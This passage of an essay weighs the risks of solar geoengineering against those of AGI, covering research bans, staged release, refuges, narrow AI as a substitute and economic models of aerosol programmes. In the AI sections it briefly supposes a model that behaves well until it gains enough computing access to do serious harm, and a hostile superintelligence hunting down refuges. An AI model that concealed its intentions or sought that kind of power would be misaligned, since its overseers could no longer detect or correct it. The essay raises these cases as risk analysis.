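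Research therefore increases the danger if people would otherwise abstain, and reduces it if they would otherwise gamble. Smith expects them to gamble. He thinks a ban on research would not stop future generations from using aerosols if they were desperate enough, and they would know less about what might go wrong. This is plausible for aerosols, since it is already known from volcanoes that the method cools the Earth. It is much less plausible for AGI, which nobody can launch until somebody has done the research needed to build it. Research on making AI safe is easier to defend, though it can also encourage a launch if people overestimate how much safer the technology has become.

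### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described another problem of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they understand it, so many companies and customers depend on it that it is hard to change.

Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes several kinds of cases in which people have coped with the dilemma. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already know what the exhaust fumes from a newly designed engine can do. Nuclear power stations can fail in ways that nobody predicted, but there are few of them, and skilled operators can add several layers of protection.

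Scientists can also pause research while they study the danger. They did this in the 1970s, after they began combining DNA from different organisms, then resumed the work under stricter laboratory rules. No disaster followed, though Parson admits this might have been luck.

Parson puts climate engineering and AI among the harder cases. Much of the danger depends on how people use them and react to them, and each name covers many different things. He recommends starting to regulate such technologies early, with rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more. The drawback is that experts would have more power and elected politicians less.

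Early rules look most practical for AI now, while it resembles nuclear power in having only a small number of large sites to inspect.

### Gradual use and a planned ending

People can learn about a technology by using it on a small scale, as long as they can still stop. Smith suggests that an aerosol programme could begin near the poles and move towards the equator as scientists learned more. Only about 1% of people live in those polar regions, and protecting the ice there would slow the rise in sea levels everywhere. He acknowledges that Indigenous peoples in the far north might object to outsiders interfering with their lives again without permission. Scientists would also learn less from a polar programme about how a larger one would affect the monsoon.

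Starting a programme slowly does not guarantee that it can be ended quickly. The backup equipment that Parker and Irvine recommend would help keep a programme running but would not help end it.

Baur, Nauels and colleagues (2023), in *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, estimated how long a programme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might have to last. They took 355 possible emissions paths consistent with countries' pledges for 2030, extended them to 2500, and ran each through 600 versions of a climate model. In each run, the programme held warming at 1.5 °C until the temperature would have stayed there without it. On every path that matched current ambition, the programme lasted more than 100 years, even when the climate responded as favourably as possible. In about 15% of all runs, it lasted more than 470 years.

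These programmes are long partly because they aim for 1.5 °C, which the world has already nearly reached. A programme that held warming at 2 °C could end sooner. Baur and colleagues also conclude that nobody could predict a programme's length at the start, because it would depend on future emissions, how much carbon dioxide people could remove from the air, and how the climate responded. A government could promise to stop using aerosols after 50 years, but its successors might be unable to do so safely.

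The usual plan for ending a solar geoengineering programme is to remove carbon dioxide until the planet no longer needs shading. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) finds that even a breakthrough in carbon removal would not ensure a safe exit. Removal would have to offset new emissions as well as clear the carbon already in the air. Cheap removal would also lower the price of emitting carbon, which would encourage people to emit more.

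Suppose the concentration of carbon dioxide reaches 500 parts per million and people want to return it to about 427, the present level in the model. At the model's rate for converting concentration to mass, they would have to remove about 570 billion tonnes. Machines that removed 15 billion tonnes a year would take 38 years if all emissions had stopped, and 57 years if people still emitted 5 billion tonnes a year. If people emitted 15 billion tonnes a year, the concentration would never fall. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. This is a rough calculation because it leaves out the carbon that oceans and forests absorb or release.

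### Staged release of AI

An AI company can release a model to a few users first, then to more, and stop if something goes wrong. This works well for faults that are fairly common and do limited harm. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but a trial of 100,000 uses would almost certainly reveal it.

A small trial is much less useful if the first failure could be catastrophic, or if a model behaves well until it can access enough computers to do serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any release. The stages should therefore start inside the company, with limits on what a model can reach while its developers are training and testing it.

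Each stage must also be reversible, so publishing a model for anyone to copy should come last, if at all.

### Refuges and food reserves

Another way to reduce the downside is to help civilization survive a failure by creating refuges, which are protected places with enough people, supplies and knowledge to rebuild. A refuge often does not make a dangerous launch more acceptable, because it would also protect people from the dangers of not launching.

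The table shows how a refuge would affect the highest launch risk that someone who cared only about survival should accept.

| Type of refuge | Chance of survival without the technology | Chance of survival after a successful launch | Highest acceptable launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| Saves civilization from a quarter of all disasters | 92.5% | 99.25% | 9.1% |
| Saves it from a quarter of other disasters, but never from a failed launch | 92.5% | 99.25% | 6.8% |

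A refuge that protects equally well against every catastrophe does not change how much risk from the technology is acceptable. It is still worth building because it improves the chance of survival whether or not people use the technology.

The last row is probably closer to the truth for AGI. A remote shelter could protect people from a pandemic or the aftermath of a nuclear war, but a hostile superintelligence could find it. Building refuges therefore makes abstaining from AGI safer, which is a reason to take less risk with it.

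Refuges and food reserves would help more if an aerosol programme failed, because the survivors would face hunger and heat instead of an intelligent enemy. But the rapid warming could last for decades, so a year's supply of grain would only give farmers some time to adapt. They would also need seeds suited to a hotter climate, stored in enough places that people could reach them without long-distance transport.

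### Getting the benefit more safely

A safer substitute is useful even if it provides only part of the benefit. Suppose success is worth 100 and the baseline is 60, so the acceptable risk is 40%. A substitute that provides half of the gain raises the baseline to 80 and lowers the acceptable risk to 20%. One that provides three quarters of the gain lowers it to 10%.

The obvious substitute for AGI is narrow AI, which works only in the field it was designed for. Baum says people don't expect narrow AI to take over the world, because that would require ability in many fields. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases, but it can't persuade a politician or plan a cyberattack.

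A narrow system can still be dangerous. One that designs medicines might also help someone design a poison. Baum adds that progress in narrow AI may make AGI easier to build. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer general systems, since one product can do many jobs.

How well narrow AI can replace AGI depends on what people want. Narrow AI might provide many of the treatments people want for particular diseases, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who hopes to live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's timing example, if narrow AI increased people's average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the best wait before launching AGI would rise only from nine and a half years to about 11, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 16%.

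Clean energy is a better-established substitute, although it costs much more than aerosols. Hartzmark and Shue put the harm from climate change at around $10 trillion a year, the cost of dealing with it at around $1 trillion, and the cost of a full aerosol programme at $10 to $20 billion. By these figures, emissions cuts that prevented a fifth of the harm would bring benefits worth twice their cost. But a government short of money might still choose aerosols, which would cost at most a fiftieth as much.

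Clean energy is also slow to replace fossil fuels. Smith pointed out in 2022 that fossil fuels still supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, as they had when he was born, despite the rapid growth of wind and solar power.

Adaptation can help sooner. Air conditioning, cooler buildings and hardier crops protect people from heat that has already arrived, and a city can pay for them without other countries' agreement. These measures can fail too, as air conditioning does in a power cut, but the failure affects one region instead of the whole planet. Adaptation is weakest where people work outdoors or can't afford electricity. If rich countries want poor ones not to use aerosols, helping them pay for adaptation is one of the better offers they can make.

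The prospect of using aerosols might hold back the safer options. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, expecting to use aerosols later lowers the best carbon tax today by only about 3.4%. But once aerosols are in use, they discourage research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, when the underlying warming would be about 3.1 °C by the model's formula. Governments could counter this by paying for the research directly, an option the model does not include.

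Hartzmark and Shue nevertheless find that people are better off with aerosols under most of their assumptions. In their main case, a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before anyone uses aerosols. When it doesn't, cooling from the aerosols prevents decades of damage. They assume a 0.5% chance each year that the programme stops for good, or 39% over a century. Aerosols can leave people worse off if a stop is much more likely and would do serious harm even at moderate levels of carbon.

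But the worst outcome in their main case is much milder than the one Baum fears. At 800 parts per million, stopping the aerosols permanently reduces productivity by 12.5%, on top of the damage from the returning heat. Their result is a serious argument against ruling out aerosols on economic grounds, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether cooling the planet is worth risking the end of civilization.
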